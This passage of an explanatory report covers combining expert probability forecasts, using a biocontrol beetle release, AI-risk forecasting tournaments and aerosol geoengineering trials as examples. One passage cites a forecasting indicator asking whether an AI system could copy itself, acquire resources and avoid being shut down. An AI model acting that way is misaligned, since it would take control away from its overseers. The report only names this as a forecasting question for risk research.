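| B | 40 to 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
| C | 45 to 55 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

C's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, so her information score is three times as high. But her calibration score is less than 1/400 of A's, so her narrower ranges don't make up for her poor calibration. The analyst usually also sets a calibration cutoff and gives no weight to experts who score below it. He picks the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions.

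He then averages the experts' whole probability distributions, using these weights. A common mistake is to average their figures instead. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends with equal weights gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

Cooke and colleagues give an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.46 times the error from using the median of an equally weighted pool. A government can get this improvement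 without any seed questions.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and most judge it badly. Cooke and colleagues examined 530 experts from 49 studies carried out since 2006. About three quarters did so poorly on the seed questions that a standard statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated.

Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the answers to a panel's questions rarely become known, which is why experts are consulted. The weights can therefore rarely be tested on those questions, though that would be ideal. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.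 If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

In the 33 studies, the combined score on test questions not used to set the weights was typically 1.4 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. On the questions used to set the weights, it was typically 3.4 times as high, which overstates the advantage of performance weighting.

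The gain comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss of calibration for the extra information. A government that fears losing a whole crop might disagree, because it cares mostly about the upper end of the range and would prefer a wide range to one that leaves out the worst case.

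Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant difference in 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest, a method that Colson and Cooke consider unfair to performance weights.

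A coin example shows how a weighted pool can do badly when it is tested on tosses left out of the weighting. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pool gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. If the analyst removes a head instead, the pool gives that head a chance of only 32%, so it does badly on every toss it has to predict.

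Colson and Cooke's own method has a different weakness, since with ten seed questions it leaves only two for the test. The weights can also vary greatly between splits. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split, and seven of those had weights that ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support performance weighting in general, but not the particular weights a panel ends up with.

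### Seed questions and unprecedented events

An expert might score well on seed questions because of a lucky choice of topics, or because she was less tired than her colleagues. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 artificial panels for each study by randomly reassigning the real answers, so that each artificial expert had a mixture of different people's answers. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the differences between experts were due to chance.

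Skill therefore carries over from one seed question to the next, but it may not carry over to the question the government cares about. A seed question has an answer because someone has already measured something similar. An entomologist who is good at predicting the results of feeding trials may be no better than her colleagues at predicting what a breeding population will do after ten years in the wild.

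A forecaster's strong record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people earned a strong record on AI capabilities by taking steady trends seriously, but that their methods work badly for politics, which increasingly shapes how AI will develop. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds of question.

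Low scores on seed questions are probably more informative than high ones. In the shuffling test, random shuffling reproduced the very bad scores less often than the very good ones. An expert who overstates her certainty about familiar beetles is also unlikely to become careful about an unfamiliar one. The government could reasonably use seed questions to give overconfident experts less weight, but giving almost all the weight to the top scorer would be risky.

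### Nine low estimates and one high one

Suppose the ten entomologists also estimate the chance that the beetles will destroy the region's main crop, which would cost $10 billion. Apart from this risk, a release is worth $20 million. Nine experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10. Three common pooling rules then give these results:

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss | Best choice |
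|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.01% | $101 million | Do not release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.02% | $2 million | Release |
| Median | 0.01% | $1 million | Release |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the experts hold rival theories and the government considers each expert equally likely to be right. The dissenter's theory then has a 10% chance of being correct and implies a 10% risk if it is, so the overall risk is at least 1%. But the mean depends almost entirely on her estimate. If the other nine experts lowered theirs to one in a billion, the mean would still be 1%, so one careless or alarmist expert can determine the decision.

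To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, so that 0.1 becomes 1 to 9, then multiplies the ten experts' odds together and takes the tenth root. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The rule is reasonable if the experts have seen much the same evidence and make their own random errors in weighing it, so that one expert's odds are three times too high and another's are three times too low.

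With the geometric mean of odds, a new finding that doubles every expert's odds also doubles the pooled odds, so the analyst gets the same answer whether he updates before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, he would get 1.8% if the experts updated first and 2.0% if he pooled first. A drawback of the geometric mean is that a single expert who answers zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the others think.

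The median protects best against misread questions, typing errors and experts who exaggerate to influence the minister. But even a large minority may not affect it. If four of the ten experts said 10%, the median would still be 0.01%.

None of these rules adds up the evidence that different people hold. Suppose two entomologists from the earlier example have each run their own tests, and each is 80% sure that the beetles are safe. If their tests were independent, someone who had seen both sets of results would be 94% sure, yet all three rules give 80%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. Analysts can correct for this by extremizing, or moving the pooled probability further towards 0 or 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding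 Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt.

Extremizing would push the pooled risk of crop loss closer to zero. This would be right if the nine confident experts had nine separate sources of evidence. If they have all read the same feeding study, their agreement adds little to the study's evidence, and extremizing would make the government overconfident about its largest risk.

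Before it chooses a rule, the government should find out why the tenth expert disagrees. If she misread the question, she can correct her answer. If she knows of a related beetle that switched to a crop, the others should probably raise their probabilities. If they still disagree after discussing it, the government has to judge how likely her theory is to be right. With these figures, the release is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 2%. Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to setting it at 10%, because she is one of ten experts.

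### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even unanimous experts can be wrong about a small risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety analyses for the Large Hadron Collider as their main case. An analysis that reports a tiny probability gives the risk on the assumption that its theory, model and calculations are sound. The full probability also includes the case in which they are not:

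P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of crop loss at 1 in 10,000. There is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and in that case the risk is 5%. The total is then

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700, which is six times the reported figure. If the analysts refined their model until it gave one in a billion, the total would only fall to 1 in 2,000, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A second analysis built on different methods would help more. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, both would be flawed only once in 10,000 cases.

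Somebody has to make up the 1% and the 5%, and an opponent of the release could choose numbers that make any project look dangerous. A flawed analysis may also have reached the right answer. But setting the chance of a flaw to zero is also a choice, and a less plausible one. To set the risk if the analysis is flawed, the government could use what it would have believed without the analysis, such as the share of insects released in the past that later attacked a crop.

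### When the most optimistic actor decides

A pooled estimate protects the public only if someone with control over the decision follows it. Suppose five neighbouring countries could each release the beetles, and a release would do more harm than good. Each government judges the matter honestly and independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is

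1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each inject sulfate into the stratosphere, and with the same 10% error rate the chance of a wrong decision would be 88%. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen, because the most favourable estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate tends to be too high. They also cite Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not.

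The calculation assumes that the governments make independent errors. If they all relied on the same study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be closer to 10%.

In one of the three kinds of remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, the governments share their evidence and reasoning, though they might still disagree afterwards, and the evidence is sometimes dangerous to share. In another, each government becomes more cautious on its own. A government's decision to release matters only if all the others refrain, so it should ask what the beetles are likely to be worth given that four other governments have judged against them. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for a similar reason, since the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize most. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, where true values and errors both have a standard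 deviation of 1, someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. When four can act, each should act only on an estimate above 1.

Finally, the governments could keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Under a majority vote, at least three of the five would have to be wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen government decide for all five would cut the risk from 41% to 10%. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem. If a release were beneficial and each government had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

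Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among countries able to release the beetles favours release, because it leaves out those that considered the idea, rejected it and never bred any. It also leaves out people who would have to live with the result. It may be unfair to count the vote of a government that intends to go ahead even if it loses.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies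 may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting it. The objection is most convincing where failures are easy to undo, unlike the introduction of rabbits to Australia, because a society can then keep what works and drop the rest.

### How such judgments have turned out

The 2022 forecasts that underestimated AI's MMLU score came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants also estimated the chance of disasters by 2100, discussed their estimates in teams and could earn money by persuading one another. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

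Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The format may also have contributed. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for replies, and another doubts that such complicated topics could be discussed well in written comment threads. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

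Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat formulas that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

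The forecasters underestimated AI progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad even more than on MMLU. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. But the forecasters overestimated climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Correcting every forecast for general pessimism about technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

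The tournament results offer little guidance on whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. Participants who were accurate on the short-run questions gave similar estimates of long-run risk to those who were not, so weighting by accuracy would barely have changed the pooled estimates. A government that instead favored superforecasters for their record in earlier tournaments would have chosen the group whose AI forecasts were less accurate.

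More recent forecasts repeat the error about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

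No pooling rule could have corrected forecasts that were nearly all wrong in the same direction. Adding company leaders to the panel would have helped, but in early 2025 an organiser would have had good reason to leave them out, since they profit when people expect rapid progress. Todd attributes his misses partly to uncertainty about whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024. His forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

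Forecasters have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several AI tests with the year-end scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's review were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

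## Scenario elicitation and early indicators

Nobody can score the entomologists' forecasts for the tenth year after a release until that year comes, but some events that would lead to crop damage would be visible much sooner. In scenario elicitation, analysts use structured questions to ask experts what would cause each of several possible futures and what its early signs would be. If the government can observe a sign before the point of commitment, it can turn that sign into an indicator question, which resolves in time to affect the decision.

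### When an indicator is worth waiting for

Suppose early feeding tests have gone well, and the panel now puts the chance that the beetles will attack a crop at 10%. A release would bring in $15 million, and an attack would cost $100 million. If p is the chance of an attack, a release has an expected value of 15 − 100p million dollars, which is $5 million at 10%. A release is justified as long as p is below 15%.

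One expert explains how the beetles could start attacking crops. Hungry females would first lay eggs on bean plants, and a cage experiment could show within two years whether they do. The panel puts the chance that the experiment shows this at 20%. If it does, the panel will raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to 30%. If it doesn't, the panel will lower the estimate to 5%. To be consistent, the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one, as they do here (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%).

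If the government waits for the experiment, it will cancel the release if eggs appear. Otherwise it will go ahead, and the release will be worth 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 3 more than releasing the beetles now. That difference is the experiment's quasi-option value, the most the government should spend on research and delay to get the result.

Another expert suggests counting the eggs that each female lays. A high count also has a 20% chance, but it would raise the estimate to only 12%, and a low count would lower it to 9.5%. The government would release the beetles in either case, so the count has no value for this decision. It would matter only if the threshold for a release were between 9.5% and 12%.

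### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding good indicators for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, mostly in this order:

1. The expert estimates the probability of the final outcome.
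2. She lists events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that have at least a 10% chance and that would raise her estimate a lot.
3. She picks the best one, adds detail and says what her estimate would be if it happened.
4. She repeats this for two later dates, following a path of increasingly strong warnings.

The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch is an event that happens or doesn't and each path ends in a revised estimate. Question writers then turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done any of several things to a country's people, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of them for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

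Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each question on a shorter list. They estimated how likely the event was, P(c), and how likely extinction would be if it happened, P(U|c). The estimate if it didn't happen, P(U|¬c), follows by arithmetic. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the expected change in the final estimate, which they called its value of information:

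VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U|c)) − P(¬c) × H(P(U|¬c))

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0 or 100%. Dividing the score by H(P(U)) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. This share can be compared across people who start from very different estimates.

A question can score well and still be useless for a particular decision. The table applies the formula to four possible indicators for the beetles, starting from a 10% chance of an attack.

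| Estimate if the indicator appears | Estimate if it doesn't | Chance that it appears | Uncertainty removed | Gain to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 13.6% | $3 million |
| 12% | 9.5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 14% | 2% | 67% | 6.9% | 0 |
| 18% | 8% | 20% | 2.4% | $0.6 million |

The third indicator removes almost three times as much uncertainty as the fourth, but it can't change the decision because 14% is still below the threshold. A government could use the score to shorten a long list of questions, but it should then check which of the remaining questions could move its estimate across the threshold.

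### What the AI-risk study found

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of 11 concerned experts put it at 16.8%. Both groups rated the question about frozen assets and lost votes the most informative of those for 2030. However, its high score among the superforecasters came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18%, but on average it would not have changed their estimates. With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

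McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they compared scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sources were equally good. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess played by language models removed almost no uncertainty.

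The comparison favours the interviews, because forecasting sites don't select questions for how informative they are about extinction. Even the interview questions for 2030 removed only 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The scores also depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing those predictions by surveying the participants again once questions begin to resolve in 2030.

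The method takes a lot of work, but some versions take less. Metaculus has "conditional pairs", in which forecasters estimate the chance of one event both if another happens and if it doesn't. It also held a two-day workshop at which forecasters and subject experts used scenarios and forecasts to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. Forecasters answered many of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) under specific scenarios of AI progress. This helps separate the risk that rapid progress adds from the risk that exists anyway.

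### What indicators can settle between opponents

Indicators might also help people who disagree about a risk, since they could agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, debated and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

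One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would reassure those already worried. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

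There is a mathematical reason why the figure is so low. When opponents agree on how likely an indicator is, they can't expect it to bring them closer together. Suppose one entomologist puts the chance of a crop attack at 25% and another puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that the beetles will lay eggs on beans. If eggs appear, the first will move to 45% and the second to 3%, a gap of 42 points. If not, they will move to 20% and 0.5%, a gap of 19.5 points. The average of these gaps, weighted by their chances, is 24 points, the same as the gap now.

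An indicator can bring opponents closer if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the first entomologist thinks eggs are 60% likely and would move from 25% to 35% if they appear, or to 10% if they don't. The second thinks eggs are 5% likely and would move from 1% to 10.5% or 0.5%. If no eggs appear, the gap between them will shrink from 24 points to 9.5. Opponents should therefore look for near-term events on which their predictions differ. Such events are hard to find in the debate about AI because experts and superforecasters often agree about the next few years, as the Institute's 2022 tournament showed.

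Much of the dispute is about what will happen after 2030, which no indicator for 2030 can measure. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Several indicators together might settle more than 5% of the dispute. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that it did not ask how the answers to different questions were correlated, so nobody can simply add up the indicators' effects.

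### Cross-impact analysis

Conditional trees grow quickly as events are added. When McCaslin and colleagues combined four warning events, the superforecasters had to consider 16 possible futures. Cross-impact analysis can handle more factors because experts judge them in pairs. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) describes a common version called cross-impact balance analysis. Experts choose the factors that matter and give each a few possible states. They then score, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another.

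A scenario assigns one state to every factor. To test it, the analyst calculates how much support each possible state receives from the rest of the scenario:

support for state l of factor j = Σ C(zᵢ → l)

where zᵢ is the state of factor i, C is the experts' score for its effect on state l, and the sum runs over all factors except j. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support, or tied for it.

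Suppose a scenario has scarce weed, few bean fields and beetles that eat only the weed. The experts gave scarce weed a score of −2 for "eats only weed" and +2 for "also eats crops". They gave few bean fields +1 for "eats only weed" and −1 for "also eats crops". The totals are −1 for "eats only weed" and +1 for "also eats crops", so the scenario contradicts the experts' scores by including the lower-scoring outcome. An optimistic minister could easily have proposed it, because each part sounds reasonable alone.

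Ross and Ross use 15 factors with three states each, which allows more than 14 million scenarios, so the search needs a computer. An analyst can also hold one factor in one state and see which harmful scenarios remain consistent. If changing that factor rules out most of them, the factor is a good subject for an indicator question. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily likely, and Ross and Ross warn that it may not even make sense as a story.

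### Warning signs from causal maps

Experts can also look for early signs by mapping how milestones depend on one another, as Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose for major advances in AI in *Artificial Canaries*. Researchers first collect milestones on the way to the advance by asking experts questions suited to their knowledge. They might ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of their everyday methods, and psychologists which human abilities machines still lack. The experts then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Milestones that underpin many others serve as "canaries", or early warning signs.

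Mapping suits cases in which experts understand how a technology works but are reluctant to give probabilities. Cremer and Whittlestone caution that numbers can convey false certainty on such broad questions. But a map without numbers can't show whether a canary would move an estimate past the threshold for action. The government could use a map to find candidate canaries and then ask forecasters how much each would change their estimates.

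### Triggers set in advance

In an adaptive plan, the decision-maker chooses a first step and writes down which later observations, called triggers, will change the plan, and how. The government might plan to breed beetles for release in three years, but cancel the release if caged females lay eggs on beans in either of the first two years. A stage gate applies the same idea to a deployment already under way.

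It is best to set triggers before any results come in, because officials who have spent two years preparing a release will be tempted to dismiss a few eggs. If they ignore the trigger with probability q, its value falls from $3 million to $3(1 − q) million, as with lock-in after a trial. Eggs would appear in 20 cases out of 100, and 14 of these would be false alarms, in which the beetles would never have attacked a crop. The trigger would also miss four of the ten cases in which the beetles would attack. It is still worth having, because the 14 needless cancellations cost much less than the six attacks it prevents.

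The wording of a trigger can decide whether it works in time. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had AI models write indicator questions and measured how far prices on a prediction market moved when each one resolved. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. One model's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another's required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The arrest of two suspects on 25 October moved the market by 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to the arrests.

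Triggers should also depend on events rather than experts' latest estimates, which can move back and forth. FutureSearch (2026) tracked three forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. It recorded their median dates for an AI that could match the best company engineers at any coding task. During 2025, all three moved their dates towards FutureSearch's more conservative one. In early 2026, two of them moved back.

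The same warning can raise or lower an estimate of risk, depending on how people are likely to respond. The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems froze assets or blocked votes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such a shock might lead governments to act. The Institute replied that the sample was very small and that the experts might not expect this kind of event to prompt a useful response. In its study of disagreement, the worried group would have become less worried after incidents that killed many people, mostly because they expected a strong reaction. A government choosing its response should therefore ask for a separate estimate for each option.

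### Simulated expert panels

Ross and Ross replaced the whole workshop with AI. A single language model played five experts, who discussed Germany's energy transition to 2050, agreed on the 15 factors and all the scores, and gave each score a confidence level. A program then simulated 10,000 paths to 2050, varying the scores most where confidence was low. Ten simulated stakeholders chose one of four shortlisted paths, and another simulated panel turned the chosen path into figures for energy models.

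The process is easy to repeat with different assumptions, and its transcripts record the reasons for every score in more than 250,000 words. Few human panels leave such a full record. But five characters played by one model aren't five independent sources of evidence, and telling them to argue doesn't give them different knowledge. Ross and Ross show that the process works from start to finish, but they don't compare its results with a human panel's.

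CruxBench (2026) gives reasons for caution. The best model's questions moved market prices by 0.016 bits on average, whereas picking moments at random would have scored 0.007 and picking the largest movement in hindsight 0.129. Newer models may do better, because scores correlated closely with general ability.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would disagree. The researchers then generated many forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find the actual disagreements. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled randomly between them. Before one basketball game, for example, a model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about free throws, but they disagreed about how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier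 game. Analysts who use a simulated panel should therefore run it many times and compare the runs, instead of asking it which questions matter.

People may be no better at predicting which questions experts will find informative. McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to do this. For 2030, the experts' second choice was a question the team had picked at random from those that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had rated poorly.

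To validate a simulated panel, researchers could first repeat it with several models and check whether the main factors and scores stay the same. They could then give it a topic on which a human panel has finished its work but not yet published it. If the two panels' scenarios differed, outsiders who didn't know which were which could judge which were more useful. But people can be wrong too, so the strongest test would be to collect indicator questions from both panels, wait a year or two, and see which set improved forecasts more. Some comparisons of this kind have begun for ordinary forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets AI forecasts of six events beside those of an expert survey. Accurate AI forecasts there would support using AI to answer questions, but wouldn't show that AI can choose which questions to ask.

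### Vivid, missing and late scenarios

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less probable. McCaslin and colleagues saw signs of this. Their forecasters often gave inconsistent probabilities at first, and the survey software prompted them to correct the mistake. For example, a forecaster might put extinction at 0.1%, but also give some AI disaster a 5% chance and say that extinction would then be 10% likely, which implies at least 0.5%. The interviewers also noticed that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and thought their own technique might have encouraged this.

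Working through scenarios may also have raised some of the final estimates. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey on the 16 combined futures in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who took part raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five didn't change theirs. The two may have been reacting to the scenarios or to seven months of news about AI, and there was no comparison group to show which. A government could find out by asking half its panel for an estimate before they see any scenarios and the other half afterwards.

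A panel may also fail to think of the future that matters most. Existing questions on forecasting sites fully or mostly covered only two of the 31 suggestions about AI alignment that came out of the interviews. The interviews had gaps too, because 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. Reber and colleagues found 28 separate disagreements in nine forecasts of a typical basketball game, all based on the same scouting reports, and the number was still rising with each forecast they added. A few interviews are therefore unlikely to cover all the possibilities for a new technology.

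A panel can allow for this by estimating the risk that remains if none of its warnings appears. The superforecasters thought that even if none of their four events happened, the risk of extinction would be 0.3 times their current estimate. In the beetle example, a 5% risk remains if no eggs appear, and that case accounts for four of the ten percentage points of risk today. The government shouldn't treat a lack of warnings as proof that a release is safe.

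The evidence that indicators arrive too late is stronger. In the conditional trees study, questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 removed 5.9% of the concerned experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030. This difference was statistically significant despite the small sample, but the superforecasters saw little difference between the two periods. The interviewers had planned to ask about 2030, 2050 and 2070 but had to let experts choose their own dates because some expected the decisive events much sooner.

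Some indicators are informative only because the harm has already begun. The question the superforecasters found most informative was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without the world responding effectively. A government that waited for that answer would learn a great deal about the risk of extinction, but only after a catastrophe. An earlier sign can be worth more even if it is weaker. The egg-laying experiment is worth $3 million if the result arrives before the beetles leave quarantine and nothing afterwards. The weaker indicator in the table, which moves the estimate to 18% or 8%, is still worth $600,000 if it comes in time.

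## Staged rollouts: testing stratospheric aerosols in steps

In a staged rollout, a government deploys in increasingly large steps and checks the results of each before taking the next, which creates early indicators. The first steps of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could be far too small to affect the weather. Climate scientists disagree about how much such small steps would reveal about a full programme.

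Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody can test stratospheric aerosol injection without carrying it out at full scale, for two reasons. First, a lasting programme would keep adding sulfur to air that already contained sulfate particles. Much of the new sulfur would settle on those particles and enlarge them, and larger particles reflect less sunlight per tonne. A single release into clean air cannot show how large they would grow. Second, normal weather variation would hide the climate's response to a small injection.

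### How long an effect takes to show

The second objection is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that summer rainfall in South Asia varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10%, and that the years are independent. Chance alone will then move the average of N years by about 10/√N per cent. A common rule is to accept an effect as real once it is twice as large as this chance variation. If s is the yearly variation and d is the effect, the wait in years is about

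N = (2s / d)²

If a full programme would cut rainfall by 10%, and smaller programmes would cut it in proportion, the waits are as follows:

| Scale of the programme | Cut in rainfall | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10% | 4 |
| Half | 5% | 16 |
| Quarter | 2.5% | 64 |
| Tenth | 1% | 400 |

An effect half as large takes four times as long to detect. The real waits would be longer, because the formula assumes that scientists know how much rain would have fallen without SAI. Chance is also as likely to shrink the measured effect as to enlarge it, so a trial of this length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the effect. Replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3 would raise that chance to 84%, but the full programme would then need nine years instead of four.

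### The case for testing below full scale

In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) tested the claim that only full-scale geoengineering would be informative. They used a climate model from the UK Met Office and dimmed the simulated sun instead of adding particles. They ran twelve 500-year simulations in which the sun's brightness rose and fell in cycles of 2 to 64 years. A repeating pattern is easier to separate from gradual warming than a constant change.

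They measured the strength of a test in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts, and their main example is a test that reflects 1 watt. The first column below gives the size of the response divided by the yearly noise. The waits come from their formula. "Within 50%" means that the standard error is half the effect, as in the rule above.

| Quantity | Response ÷ noise | Years to estimate it within 50% | Years to estimate it within 25% |
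|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
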